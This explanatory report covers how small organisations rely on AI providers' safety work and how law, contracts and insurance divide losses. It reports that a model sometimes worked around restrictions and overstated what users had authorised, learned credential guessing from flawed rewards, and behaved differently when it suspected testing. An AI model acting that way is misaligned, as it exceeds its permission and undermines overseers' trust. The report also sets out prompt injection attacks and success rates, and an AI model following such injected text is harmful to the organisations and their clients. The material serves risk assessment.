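# How small organisations allocate risk when they rely on AI providers' safety work

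## Who depends on whom when a small organisation uses an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that a company trains on very large amounts of data until it can write text, answer questions, sort documents or operate other software. Training a leading model takes computing power and specialist staff that few organisations can afford, so a handful of large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Shops, charities, clinics and town councils use them to handle letters, bookings, customer questions and job applications. A *model provider* is a company that trains a model and offers it to others. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the model in its own work or in a service it offers. A *small organisation* here means a deployer with few staff, no AI safety team and no power to negotiate the model provider's standard terms.

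A small organisation that uses an AI model depends on the provider's *safety work*, which is the training, testing, filtering and monitoring by which the provider tries to make the model behave as intended. Much of this work aims at *alignment*, which means getting a model to do what the people who build and use it actually want, including things they would never think to write down. A bookkeeping firm with six staff can neither inspect this work nor repeat it. The firm relies on the provider roughly as a restaurant relies on the maker of its gas oven. But an oven has one job and fails in a few familiar ways, while a language model has many possible uses, and how it fails depends a good deal on what the firm uses it for.

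Safety work reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them, so somebody will bear some losses. *Risk allocation* is how law, contracts and insurance divide those losses among the model provider, the firms in between, the deployer and the person harmed. *Retained risk* is the loss an organisation still bears after any payments from contracts, claims against other responsible parties and insurance. Suppose a shop pays £5,000 to a customer its chatbot misled, then recovers £1,000 from its software vendor and £2,500 from its insurer. Its retained risk is £1,500. If the vendor's contract and the insurance policy both exclude AI errors, its retained risk is the full £5,000.

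### How many small organisations use AI

In surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was under 20% among firms with four or fewer employees and 37% among those with at least 250. The Bureau saw no significant change over that period among firms with fewer than 20 employees. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) later averaged the Bureau's six most recent surveys up to 4 October 2026 and got 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 21.1% for those with five to nine, and 40.7% for those with 250 or more.

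Older American figures look much lower because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about any business function. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the form has also used the words "Super Intelligence" in place of AI, which may again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

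In Britain, the Office for National Statistics reported that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees and 49% of those with 250 or more used AI in mid-2026. Among businesses with ten or more employees, use had risen from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35%. The British and American surveys differ in their questions and size bands, so their percentages are hard to compare, but in both countries the smallest firms are a little over half as likely as the largest to use AI.

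Most of this use is modest. A Eurobarometer survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms in the EU, summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), found that 42% used AI or "algorithmic management", a wider category of software that helps managers organise work. Most of the users called their use limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. The most common application was customer service, at 47% of users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a supplement to the Census survey, reports a similar pattern in the US, where 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales. The typical small deployer therefore probably still makes its own decisions but uses AI to deal with customers, who then rely on what it produces.

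Surveys of businesses are a poor guide to charities and public bodies, though these organisations use the same tools. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, includes case studies of adopters such as a small outdoor play charity and a small arts organisation, alongside a fashion retailer and a hotel.

### From the model provider to the person harmed

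Several organisations usually stand between the model provider and whoever suffers a loss. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain. The model provider creates and trains the model. A cloud seller, which rents out computing power, often hosts the model and resells access to it. One or more software vendors, working one after another or side by side, then adapt the model for a particular trade, such as dentistry or property letting. The next organisation uses the product in its business. The last party is the recipient, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it, such as a customer who reads a chatbot's answer, an applicant whom the software ranked eleventh, or a tenant whose file has disappeared.

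The terms for these parties vary between sources. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for the firms in the middle that adapt the model, and "user" for the business at the end of the chain, which is the "deployer" under the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the "provider" is the developer of an AI system, which can be a software vendor or the company that trained the underlying model.

Each party in this chain pays the next one up, and most contracts are also between neighbouring parties. A dental practice that subscribes to booking software has an agreement with the software vendor but may well have none with the provider of the model that writes the replies. The patient has an agreement with the practice, while an unsuccessful job applicant has no agreement with anyone in the chain.

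### Buying a product, building a service or running a model

How much of an AI system a small organisation can see and change depends on how it gets the model. The easiest way is to subscribe to a finished product. The vendor picks the model, writes the instructions that go with every request, and decides which questions the assistant should decline. It may swap the model for a cheaper one without telling anyone. A dental practice in this position controls only which records the assistant can read, which features are switched on, and whether a receptionist checks the replies before they go out.

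An organisation that wants its own service can build one on a model through a paid interface, usually called an API. Its software sends text to the computers of the model provider or cloud seller, which run the model and return a reply, and the organisation pays by volume. The organisation now writes the standing instructions itself and chooses which documents to attach and which tools (email, payments, a database) the model can operate. Because the model stays on the supplier's machines, the supplier can still filter requests and watch for misuse. But the organisation has taken over the vendor's job and can make the same mistakes a vendor could. A shop with one part-time developer can build a customer service system in an afternoon, and usually none of its suppliers will review it.

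Some model providers publish the model as a file for anyone to download. An organisation that runs such a model on its own or rented computers keeps its data to itself and decides when to change versions. The behaviour the model learned in training comes with the file, but the filters and monitoring that run on the provider's computers do not, so the organisation has to supply its own or go without. It can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can weaken the original safety training even when nobody intends it to.

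A small organisation gains control as it moves from a subscription to an API to a downloaded model, but it also takes on a larger share of the safety work. One organisation may well use all three at once. A housing charity might subscribe to an AI note-taker, have a volunteer build an advice chatbot through an API, and run a downloaded model on a laptop for confidential case files. It would rely on different people for each, which a single assessment of "the charity's AI" would miss.

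### What each party knows

A model provider has tested its model on many tasks and knows a fair amount about how it fails, but it does not know that a letting agency in Leeds is about to use the model to answer questions about deposits. The agency knows the deposit rules, its tenants, and what a wrong answer would cost them, but it knows almost nothing about the model. The vendor in the middle knows something about the model and the agency's work, but not everything about either. Reed and colleagues observe that the firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the companies that train them, even though they customise the models for the settings where harm actually happens.

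Reed and colleagues give three reasons why knowledge of the risks tends not to pass down the chain with the product. Firms keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A firm may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks appear only when components run together. For example, a model that summarises documents accurately, a folder that still contains last year's price list, and an instruction to keep answers short are each harmless alone, but together they can produce a quotation that gives the wrong price with no caveat.

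Publication helps with the first of these. Model providers issue *system cards*, reports on a model's tested abilities, failures and safeguards, and a determined reader can learn a lot from one. But a system card describes the model before anyone connects it to a letting agency's files. It also gives the provider no information about how customers use the model, and the provider cannot test for a use it doesn't know about.

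Small firms rely every day on things they do not understand, and nobody thinks a courier firm irresponsible for driving a van whose brakes it could not have designed. Relying on an AI model is only partly similar. Reed and colleagues note that regulation of machines such as self-driving vehicles tends to concentrate on testing and certification before anyone may use them. The tester of a vehicle knows what it is for, but the deployer of a general-purpose model decides its purpose after it has been tested, so the tests covered a different use, or at least a less specific one.

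### Three ordinary failures

The harms that matter most to a small organisation are rarely dramatic. The three cases below are invented, and the outcome of each depends on a different part of the chain.

A furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that a made-to-order sofa comes with a full refund within 60 days. The customer orders the sofa because of this, but the shop has never given refunds on made-to-order goods. The model provider knew that its models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and the shop knew its own refund policy. The harm resulted mostly from the chatbot vendor's decision to have the software compose its own answers when it could have quoted the policy page.

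A charity asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, to remove duplicates from its client database. The agent deletes the records of a father and son who share a name and an address. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. Here the charity set the goal and the agent worked out how to achieve it. They think that comparing the agent to a careless employee, for whom the employer is responsible, understates the difficulty, because an agent is less predictable than a person and may have a quite different tolerance for risk from the organisation using it. Asking the agent afterwards what happened is not much use either, because its explanation will be plausible but may have no connection with the real cause.

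A care agency uses a recruitment product that ranks applicants and gives lower scores to those with gaps in employment, which are more common among women. No single ranking looks wrong. Suppose twenty men and twenty women apply in a year, and the product shortlists ten of the men and seven of the women. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about two times in five even if the product treated both groups alike, so the agency has no good reason to suspect bias. Across a vendor's hundred such clients, the product would shortlist 1,000 of 2,000 men and 700 of 2,000 women, a gap far too large to be chance. Rejected applicants complain to the agency, although the vendor holds the data that would reveal the bias.

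### How likely, who prevents, who pays

People who argue about AI risk often confuse three separate questions. One is the factual question of how likely a failure is. The answer depends as much on how the model is used as on the model itself. If one chatbot reply in 2,000 contains a false promise, a shop that sends 200 replies a year will probably make no false promises in a given year, while a shop that sends 10,000 should expect to make about five.

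The mismatch of knowledge makes it hard to assign the duty to prevent the failure. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only where the responsible party both knows about the risk and can control it. Nobody in the chain fully meets that standard. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but have regulation take more account of what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its cloud business, helped to fund their research, though a proposal to bring suppliers further into regulation does not obviously favour it.

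The party that could most easily have prevented a loss often doesn't bear it. In the sofa case, the vendor could have avoided the trouble by including a link to the refund policy, but the customer will complain to the shop, the only firm in the chain they have dealt with. Whether the shop can recover any of the cost from the firms above it in the chain depends on terms it probably accepted with a click.

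## What a model provider's safety work covers and where it stops

Model providers train a model to behave in a certain way, test it, put filters around it, set rules for customers, and repair what goes wrong after release, roughly in that order. A small organisation gets some of this without asking, some only if it or its vendor switches it on, and some not at all. None of it is a guarantee. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers cannot yet ensure that AI systems always behave as intended.

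Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the company's safety work in detail. The two are the same model with different filters. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. Version 5.2 followed in November with the same split, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures describe the previous version. OpenAI describes similar measures for its GPT-6 Astra, including training to refuse harmful requests and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

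How much of this safety work applies to a small organisation depends mainly on how it gets the model. The first two columns of the table below follow Anthropic's arrangements. A vendor's finished product, such as dental booking software, normally belongs in the second column because the vendor built it on the API.

| Safety work | Provider's own app | Service built on the API | Downloaded model |
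|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, though fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Tests before release | General results only | General results only | General results only |
| Provider's standing instructions | Automatic | Not included | Not included |
| Filters against misuse | Automatic | Automatic | Not included |
| Checks for prompt injection | On in many products | Depends on the builder | Only if the organisation adds them |
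| Usage rules | Customer must follow them | Customer must follow them | Licence terms, if any |
| Fixes after release | Automatic | Automatic for filters | Only if the organisation installs them |

### From training to repairs

Anthropic first trains the model on a huge amount of text, then trains it further to act as an assistant with the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Paid workers help by choosing between answers and by trying to provoke bad ones. This training gives every user a model with a general disposition, but it doesn't cover a particular furniture shop's refund policy. A new version doesn't always suit the shop better, either. When asked factual questions it had to answer from memory, Fable 5.1 declined less often than the previous version and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. That might be worse for a shop, because a false promise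 harms it more than an "I don't know".

Tests before release protect customers only indirectly, by giving the provider a chance to fix the model or hold it back. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 itself, with some outside firms contributing. In one, it sent clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often the reply was harmless, meaning it gave no help. Through the API, with no *system prompt* (the standing instructions sent with every request), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which uses Anthropic's system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. Neither test included the additional safeguards that run in normal use, so the difference came from the system prompt, which cut the failure rate about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%.

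People who use claude.ai get the safety instructions in its system prompt. A letting agency whose vendor uses the same model through the API does not, because the vendor writes the system prompt. The vendor can add its own safety instructions, but Anthropic's figures don't measure how well they work. Fixes can also reach only claude.ai users at first. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it had largely dealt with some safety problems in the previous version, including some in child safety, by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and that it would address them in training for future releases.

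The instructions don't help everywhere, and they slightly increase refusals of harmless requests. In long conversations where a simulated user tried to draw the model into election abuses, it behaved appropriately 90% of the time through the API and 88% on claude.ai, a difference well within the margin of error. On claude.ai it refused 0.34% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, compared with none through the API.

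Most of the safety tests concern people who set out to do harm or who are in danger. They mostly do not cover false refund promises or deleted client records. Anthropic does test for social bias with a standard set of questions and answers, but answering those is very different from ranking care-work applicants who have gaps in their employment.

Once the model is in use, separate programs, which Anthropic calls classifiers, check for forbidden material. API customers get them automatically. In the Fable models, an older model can answer flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the first Fable model launched in June, reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filter for requests about developing advanced AI models at first worked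 invisibly. Anthropic soon called this "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and promised API customers a reason with each refusal. The reason is useful only if the customer's software handles it properly, for example if a booking system shows the patient an explanation instead of an empty box.

Protection against *prompt injection*, an attack in which text hidden in material a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions, is patchier. In many of its products, Anthropic runs detectors, or "probes", that inspect what the model has fetched before the model acts on it. Auto mode, now the default in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, adds a second check that blocks dangerous actions. An organisation that builds its own agent on the API may have neither protection. In February 2026, OpenAI added an "Elevated Risk" label to ChatGPT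 that warns people before they take potentially dangerous actions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). Such a warning helps a volunteer at a keyboard but does little for an agent that answers email overnight, when nobody is there to read it.

Customers have duties under a provider's usage rules. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones, and business customers that serve children must put additional safeguards in place. Anthropic limits its own consumer app, Claude.ai, to adults. A tutoring company that builds a homework helper for children on the API must therefore provide safeguards for users whom Anthropic doesn't allow on its own app.

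After release, a provider can change its filters for every customer at once. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocked a newly reported method of bypassing its safeguards in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August, it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, though virology and toxicology stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). An organisation that runs a downloaded model does not receive these updates and has to find out about weaknesses itself.

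### Could a small organisation do better?

A small organisation, such as a bookkeeping firm with six staff, almost certainly lacks the time and expertise to match a provider's testing for the dangers that all customers share. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attack code out of Fable 5.1, and another, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts. Neither got a working attack from the model alone. To study the model's general behaviour, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts and had experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand.

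If the firm wrote its own filters, they would probably catch fewer attacks and annoy more clients than the provider's. The provider sees attempts at misuse across its whole customer base, and when it finds a new one, it can block it for everybody. An organisation may have good reasons to run its own model instead, such as keeping confidential files in the building, but better general safety is unlikely to be one of them. It makes sense to rely on the provider for what it can test and watch, but not for what the organisation itself adds to the model.

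### Instructions, documents and long conversations

An organisation first adds its own instructions, and a careless instruction can work against the model's training. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 is more likely than its recent predecessors to follow a system prompt that tells it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. Suppose the furniture shop's owner writes "always reassure customers that their delivery is on schedule". The owner means this as a point of tone, but the model may well tell a customer that a sofa still in the factory will arrive on Tuesday.

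Anthropic's reviewers also found that in long conversations the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. These patterns weren't pervasive, and the claude.ai system prompt partly corrected them, but that correction doesn't carry over to a service built on the API. The patterns matter little to a chatbot that answers one question about parking and stops, but they matter more to a befriending service for lonely people, where conversations go on for weeks.

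Outsiders who can add text to an organisation's documents, or to an inbox the model reads, may be able to give the model instructions. This can cause more harm than an outdated price in a document.

### Connected tools and prompt injection

A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can't tell them apart with certainty, so instructions hidden in the material can hijack it. A hijacked chatbot that can only talk will say something embarrassing, but an agent that can read a client database and send email may send the database to a stranger. Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can hijack every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

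The September system card has five sets of results for Fable 5.1, and they vary widely. Each percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, except in the first row, where it is the chance of at least one success.

| Setting | Attacker | Without injection checks | With injection checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Attacks collected from public competitions | 0.1% on the first try, 1.0% within 15 tries | Not tested |
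| Controlling a screen, 14 scenarios | Automated, 200 tries each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Professional attacks, 10 tries each | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated, 200 tries each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | Stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The attacks in the first row come from Gray Swan, a security company that invites the public to try to hijack AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one of these competitions in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*, with co-authors from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government institutes. For the benchmark, Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 tries 1.0% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company and between 24% and 53%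 for most of the others. The comparison favours Anthropic, but Gray Swan ran it, and the Claude models had no special protection against injection switched on. A small organisation therefore avoids a good deal of risk just by choosing its model carefully. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The automated attackers in the coding tests were much more dangerous because Gray Swan had trained them on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic regards this as a stress test. A real attacker seldom knows the target so well, and repeated attempts raise the chance of getting caught. Repeated attempts are less likely to be caught at a small charity, where probably nobody is watching for them.

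These percentages also don't show how the successes were spread across scenarios. In the first coding test, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With the checks on, the figures were 2.05% and 18 scenarios. For an organisation whose agent reads strangers' text all day, the number of scenarios in which the attacker ever succeeded may be the more useful figure.

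In both coding tests, every successful attack came through the older Claude Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.1. The cybersecurity filter had flagged most of the test requests as suspicious and passed them to the older model. In the test with the stronger attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. A safeguard against misuse had therefore made the product weaker against prompt injection, and Anthropic is working on how its filters interact. A customer who had correctly understood that Fable 5.1 resists injection could still have been wrong to assume the same of the product.

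A reported attack success rate can depend heavily on what the test includes. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June system card for Fable 5, quoted a 0.41% success rate for automated attacks on coding tasks. In September, Anthropic reported 9.70% for Fable 5, in tests that for the first time included the hand-over to an older model. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a firm that copied 0.41% into its risk register in June had no way of knowing that the figure excluded the hand-over, which its own staff would encounter.

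No one can safely say that one kind of task is secure and another isn't. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had got through in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 hardly ever failed at screen control and was weakest at coding. The tests and attackers were different, and a small organisation's own setting will differ as well.

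An agent with wide permissions can also go wrong without an attacker. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, the model worked around a restriction to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. That rate is low for a company that watches its agents closely. After a similar lapse, a charity might only have to apologise, or it might lose its whole client list, depending on which permissions it gave the agent.

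### Fine-tuning

Some organisations fine-tune a model to write in their style or work with their forms. Even harmless training examples, such as 500 polite replies to tenants, may weaken the model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on ordinary instruction-following examples and found them more likely to help with harmful requests afterwards. One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes the same numbers that store the safety behaviour. The examples train the model to be helpful and include nothing about when to refuse.

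Even specialists get surprises of this kind. While training Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. The model then began guessing them in computer tasks that had not rewarded it for doing so. The company audited the practice tasks of that kind and removed the faulty ones from future training. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on 500 emails is unlikely to check for such side effects.

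The size of the loss depends on the model and the fine-tuning examples, so an organisation cannot simply subtract a standard amount from the figures in a system card. Those figures, including the 94.67%, describe the model as the provider released it, not the fine-tuned version. If the provider hosts the fine-tuned version, the provider's filters may still catch some of what the model would now let through, but a downloaded version runs without those filters.

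### Why the average is somebody else's failure rate

The harmful requests in Anthropic's test were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The test did not include Polish, Urdu, Spanish or Welsh, and Anthropic warns in the card that "output quality varies by language". A community advice centre in Leeds that answers in Urdu is therefore relying on results from other languages, which may well carry over to Urdu, although this test doesn't show that they do.

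Subject matter makes at least as much difference. Through the API, Fable 5.1 did almost two percentage points worse than Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, and smaller parts came from disordered eating and targeted violence. An average across 16 policy areas can hide large differences between them. If the areas counted equally, a model that failed on 3% of requests in fifteen of them and 40% in the sixteenth would have an average failure rate of 5.3%, almost exactly Fable 5.1's overall figure. The rates for the separate areas are invented, but the average alone would not rule them out.

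A florist and a drug charity could both use this invented model after reading the same system card. If one in 1,000 messages to the florist is a harmful request of an average sort, the florist's chatbot will give a harmful reply to about one message in 19,000. If half the messages to the charity fall in the sixteenth area, its chatbot will give a harmful reply to about one message in five. The figure also leaves out the florist's most likely failure, which is a wrong promise about delivery on Mother's Day.

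A provider and a small organisation using its model might not agree on what counts as a failure. Anthropic marked its test strictly, and many of the drug replies it counted as harmful discouraged drug use. In one case the model declined to give a requested injection dose, then explained how to make an injection safer. A needle exchange might consider that a good answer, but a school would not.

In some specialist fields, the filters are too strict. Even after the August changes, the general version of the model may not help a small laboratory or a poisons advice line with ordinary work in virology or toxicology. Organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can apply to Anthropic for looser filters, but a two-person consultancy has to know the scheme exists and have the time to apply.

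Models also now often suspect that they are being tested, as AISI reported in December 2026. This makes test results weaker evidence of how models behave in real use. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the suspicion appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

### Updates and withdrawals

Even after an organisation has checked that a model suits its work, a new version may soon replace it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A newer version is usually better overall, but it can be worse at the one thing an organisation cares about. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the chance of a successful injection within 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 6.5% to 1.0%, but the share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply through the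 API rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. On claude.ai that share hardly moved, so people using Anthropic's app would not have noticed a change.

Even professional testers can miss a small change in settings. Gray Swan, which tests AI models for a living, had labelled some of its earlier tests as runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without first working through the problem. But Anthropic had changed a default in the API, so the newer models used thinking unless the customer turned it off. The mislabelled results had already gone into earlier system cards when Gray Swan found the mistake. A small shop with no technical staff will probably take longer to notice that a default has changed.

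Providers also retire old models, and sometimes a model becomes unavailable without notice. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that customers lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, because of a US government export-control directive. The model was back by 1 July, with the new filter. An organisation that had built its bookings around the model in those three days would have needed another way to take bookings for nearly three weeks. An organisation running a downloaded model would have kept access throughout, but would also have kept any unfixed faults.

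## Whether model providers have reason to protect small customers

A small organisation relies on safety work it cannot inspect, so it matters whether the model provider gains anything by doing that work well. Some of the provider's staff no doubt care about customers regardless of profit, but managers leave and budgets shrink, so a customer is better protected if the provider would lose money by being careless. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when carelessness loses money for those responsible, usually focusing on drivers, polluters and makers of faulty goods.

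### The cost of accidents and of preventing them

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys this work. Suppose a model provider spends x on care and a deployer spends y. An accident would cost L, and its probability, p(x, y), falls as either of them spends more. The best outcome is the one with the lowest total cost:

x + y + p(x, y)L

That is not always the outcome with the fewest accidents, because a precaution that costs $1,000 and prevents $400 of expected loss is a waste, no matter who pays for it.

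When either party could prevent an accident alone, only the one who can do so more cheaply should take the precaution, and the law can encourage this by making that party pay for the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test that suits AI rather well, under which the loss falls on whoever is better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The law's choice would matter less if customers could negotiate, because a deployer that bore the loss could pay the provider to be more careful, but an organisation that accepts standard terms with a click can't do that.

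Which party can prevent an AI failure at the lowest cost depends on the failure. The chatbot vendor could have prevented the furniture shop's false refund promise most cheaply, since the model provider would have had to train a model that never misstates any shop's terms. For prompt injection, it is usually the provider, because one improvement it makes protects every customer.

Often both the provider and the deployer can reduce the risk, and the total cost is lowest when both act. In a hypothetical case, a deployer could lose $100,000 in a year. The provider can improve its prompt-injection checks for $200 per deployer, and the deployer can pay someone $600 to approve outgoing emails.

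| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 4% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Provider only | $200 | 2% | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| Deployer only | $600 | 2.5% | $2,500 | $3,100 |
| Both | $800 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,800 |

If the provider had to cover every loss, the deployer would have no reason to pay for checking, and the total would be $2,200. If the deployer bore every loss, the provider would have no reason to spend $200 on improving its checks, and the total would be $3,100. With these figures, reaching $1,800 requires the deployer to bear at least 60% of the loss and the provider at least 13%. An equal split would not work because, once the provider has improved its checks, approving emails reduces the expected loss by $1,000. A deployer bearing half the loss would gain only $500 from spending $600 on approval.

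Splitting the loss works here because each precaution is all or nothing. Shavell shows that when independent parties can spend a little more or less, fixed shares leave each of them spending too little, since each pays the full cost of its own care and saves only part of the loss. A negligence rule can solve this because a party that took reasonable care owes nothing and a party that alone fell short owes everything, so each has the whole loss at stake. But a court has to know what reasonable care would have been. Most judges would find it much harder to decide whether a company should have trained its model on more examples of hijacked emails than whether someone drove a van carefully.

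### A precaution worth five times its cost

Suppose a model provider could spend $1 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point for each of 5,000 small deployers. Each failure would cost the deployer $100,000. On average, the precaution would prevent 50 failures and save the deployers $5 million.

Now suppose the provider's contract includes a *liability cap*, which limits what it can owe each customer to $5,000. The precaution then saves the provider only 50 × $5,000, or $250,000. The provider would lose $750,000 by taking the precaution, even though everyone together would be $4 million better off. Shavell likewise concludes that legal ceilings on damages lead to too little care under strict liability, where the injurer pays whether or not it was careless. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) find a similar gap in a model of AI agents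 that act inside people's online accounts. The agent's provider invests too little in safety when others bear some of the harm, because it receives only part of the benefit of reducing risk.

With a cap of $20,000, this precaution would pay for itself if every deployer with a loss claimed, but many wouldn't. Shavell describes a victim who loses $100 but would have to spend $200 to sue. The victim doesn't sue, so the injurer has no reason to take a $1 precaution that would have prevented 99% of such losses. If only one in five deployers claimed, the precaution would save the provider just $50,000 under the $5,000 cap, and with no cap it would only break even. Shavell's remedy for injurers who often escape liability is to raise the damages in proportion, which here would mean five times the loss.

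The customers could also close the gap themselves. If each of the 5,000 deployers paid $150 more, the provider would recover its $750,000, and each deployer would avoid $950 of expected loss that it bears under the cap. This would be a very good bargain for the deployers, but the provider would have to convince them that the precaution was real.

In Shavell's analysis of a competitive market, customers who can see how risky each firm's product is pay less for the riskier ones, so firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a firm that spends more on care can't charge more for it, so without liability no firm spends anything on care. If customers also underestimate the average risk, they buy too much of the product.

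Small organisations are somewhere between the first two cases. Someone who reads system cards can compare models on resistance to prompt injection, where the differences are large, so a provider that improves its resistance can expect to win some business, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for false refund promises.

### What reputation would have to be worth

In the example, lost future profit from reputational damage has to make up the missing $750,000. That is $15,000 for each of the 50 failures, on top of the $5,000 the provider already pays per failure. If a small customer brings in $1,000 of profit a year and would otherwise have stayed for five years, each failure would have to drive away three customers. The harmed deployer may well leave, but two others must also hear about the failure and blame the provider. A dental practice whose booking software goes wrong will probably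 blame the software vendor, and may not know which company trained the model.

Losing a large customer can cost the provider more than the whole gap. If a bank pays $1 million a year and a fifth of that is profit, for example, losing it costs the provider $1 million over five years. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, reported in June that businesses accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year. Anthropic therefore has a strong reason to prevent failures that would upset those customers, and small customers benefit because they use the same models.

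Small customers are less protected against failures that large customers don't share. A bank is as worried about prompt injection as a charity is, and probably has staff who test for it. But it has little reason to complain about poor answers in Welsh about tenancy deposits. A large customer may also have its own safeguards against a fault, and so put less pressure on the provider to fix it. For any risk, a small organisation can reasonably ask whether a bank using the same model would insist on a fix.

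### Two models of developers and specialists

So far the deployer has been the provider's customer. Many of the firms in between, such as vendors of booking or recruitment software, are closer to business partners, because they add something to the model and sell the result. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) uses game theory to study this relationship. A "generalist" makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" adapts it for one field. They first agree how to divide the revenue, then the generalist invests in the model's performance, and finally the specialist decides how much to add. In one example, the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. With revenue of 25 and an 80:20 split, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist receives 5.

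A party that could dictate how the proceeds are split doesn't always take everything, because leaving the other a share can encourage it to invest enough to make both richer. Specialists, the firms that could sell a generalist provider's model, fall into three groups: some improve the model before selling it, some sell it unchanged, and some stay out. Their bargaining power comes from being able to walk away. A sole specialist can stop the product altogether by leaving, but a provider with thousands of specialists is hardly affected by losing a single letting-software firm. Most small vendors are closer to the second position. A vendor that resells a model unchanged also passes on whatever level of quality the provider chose.

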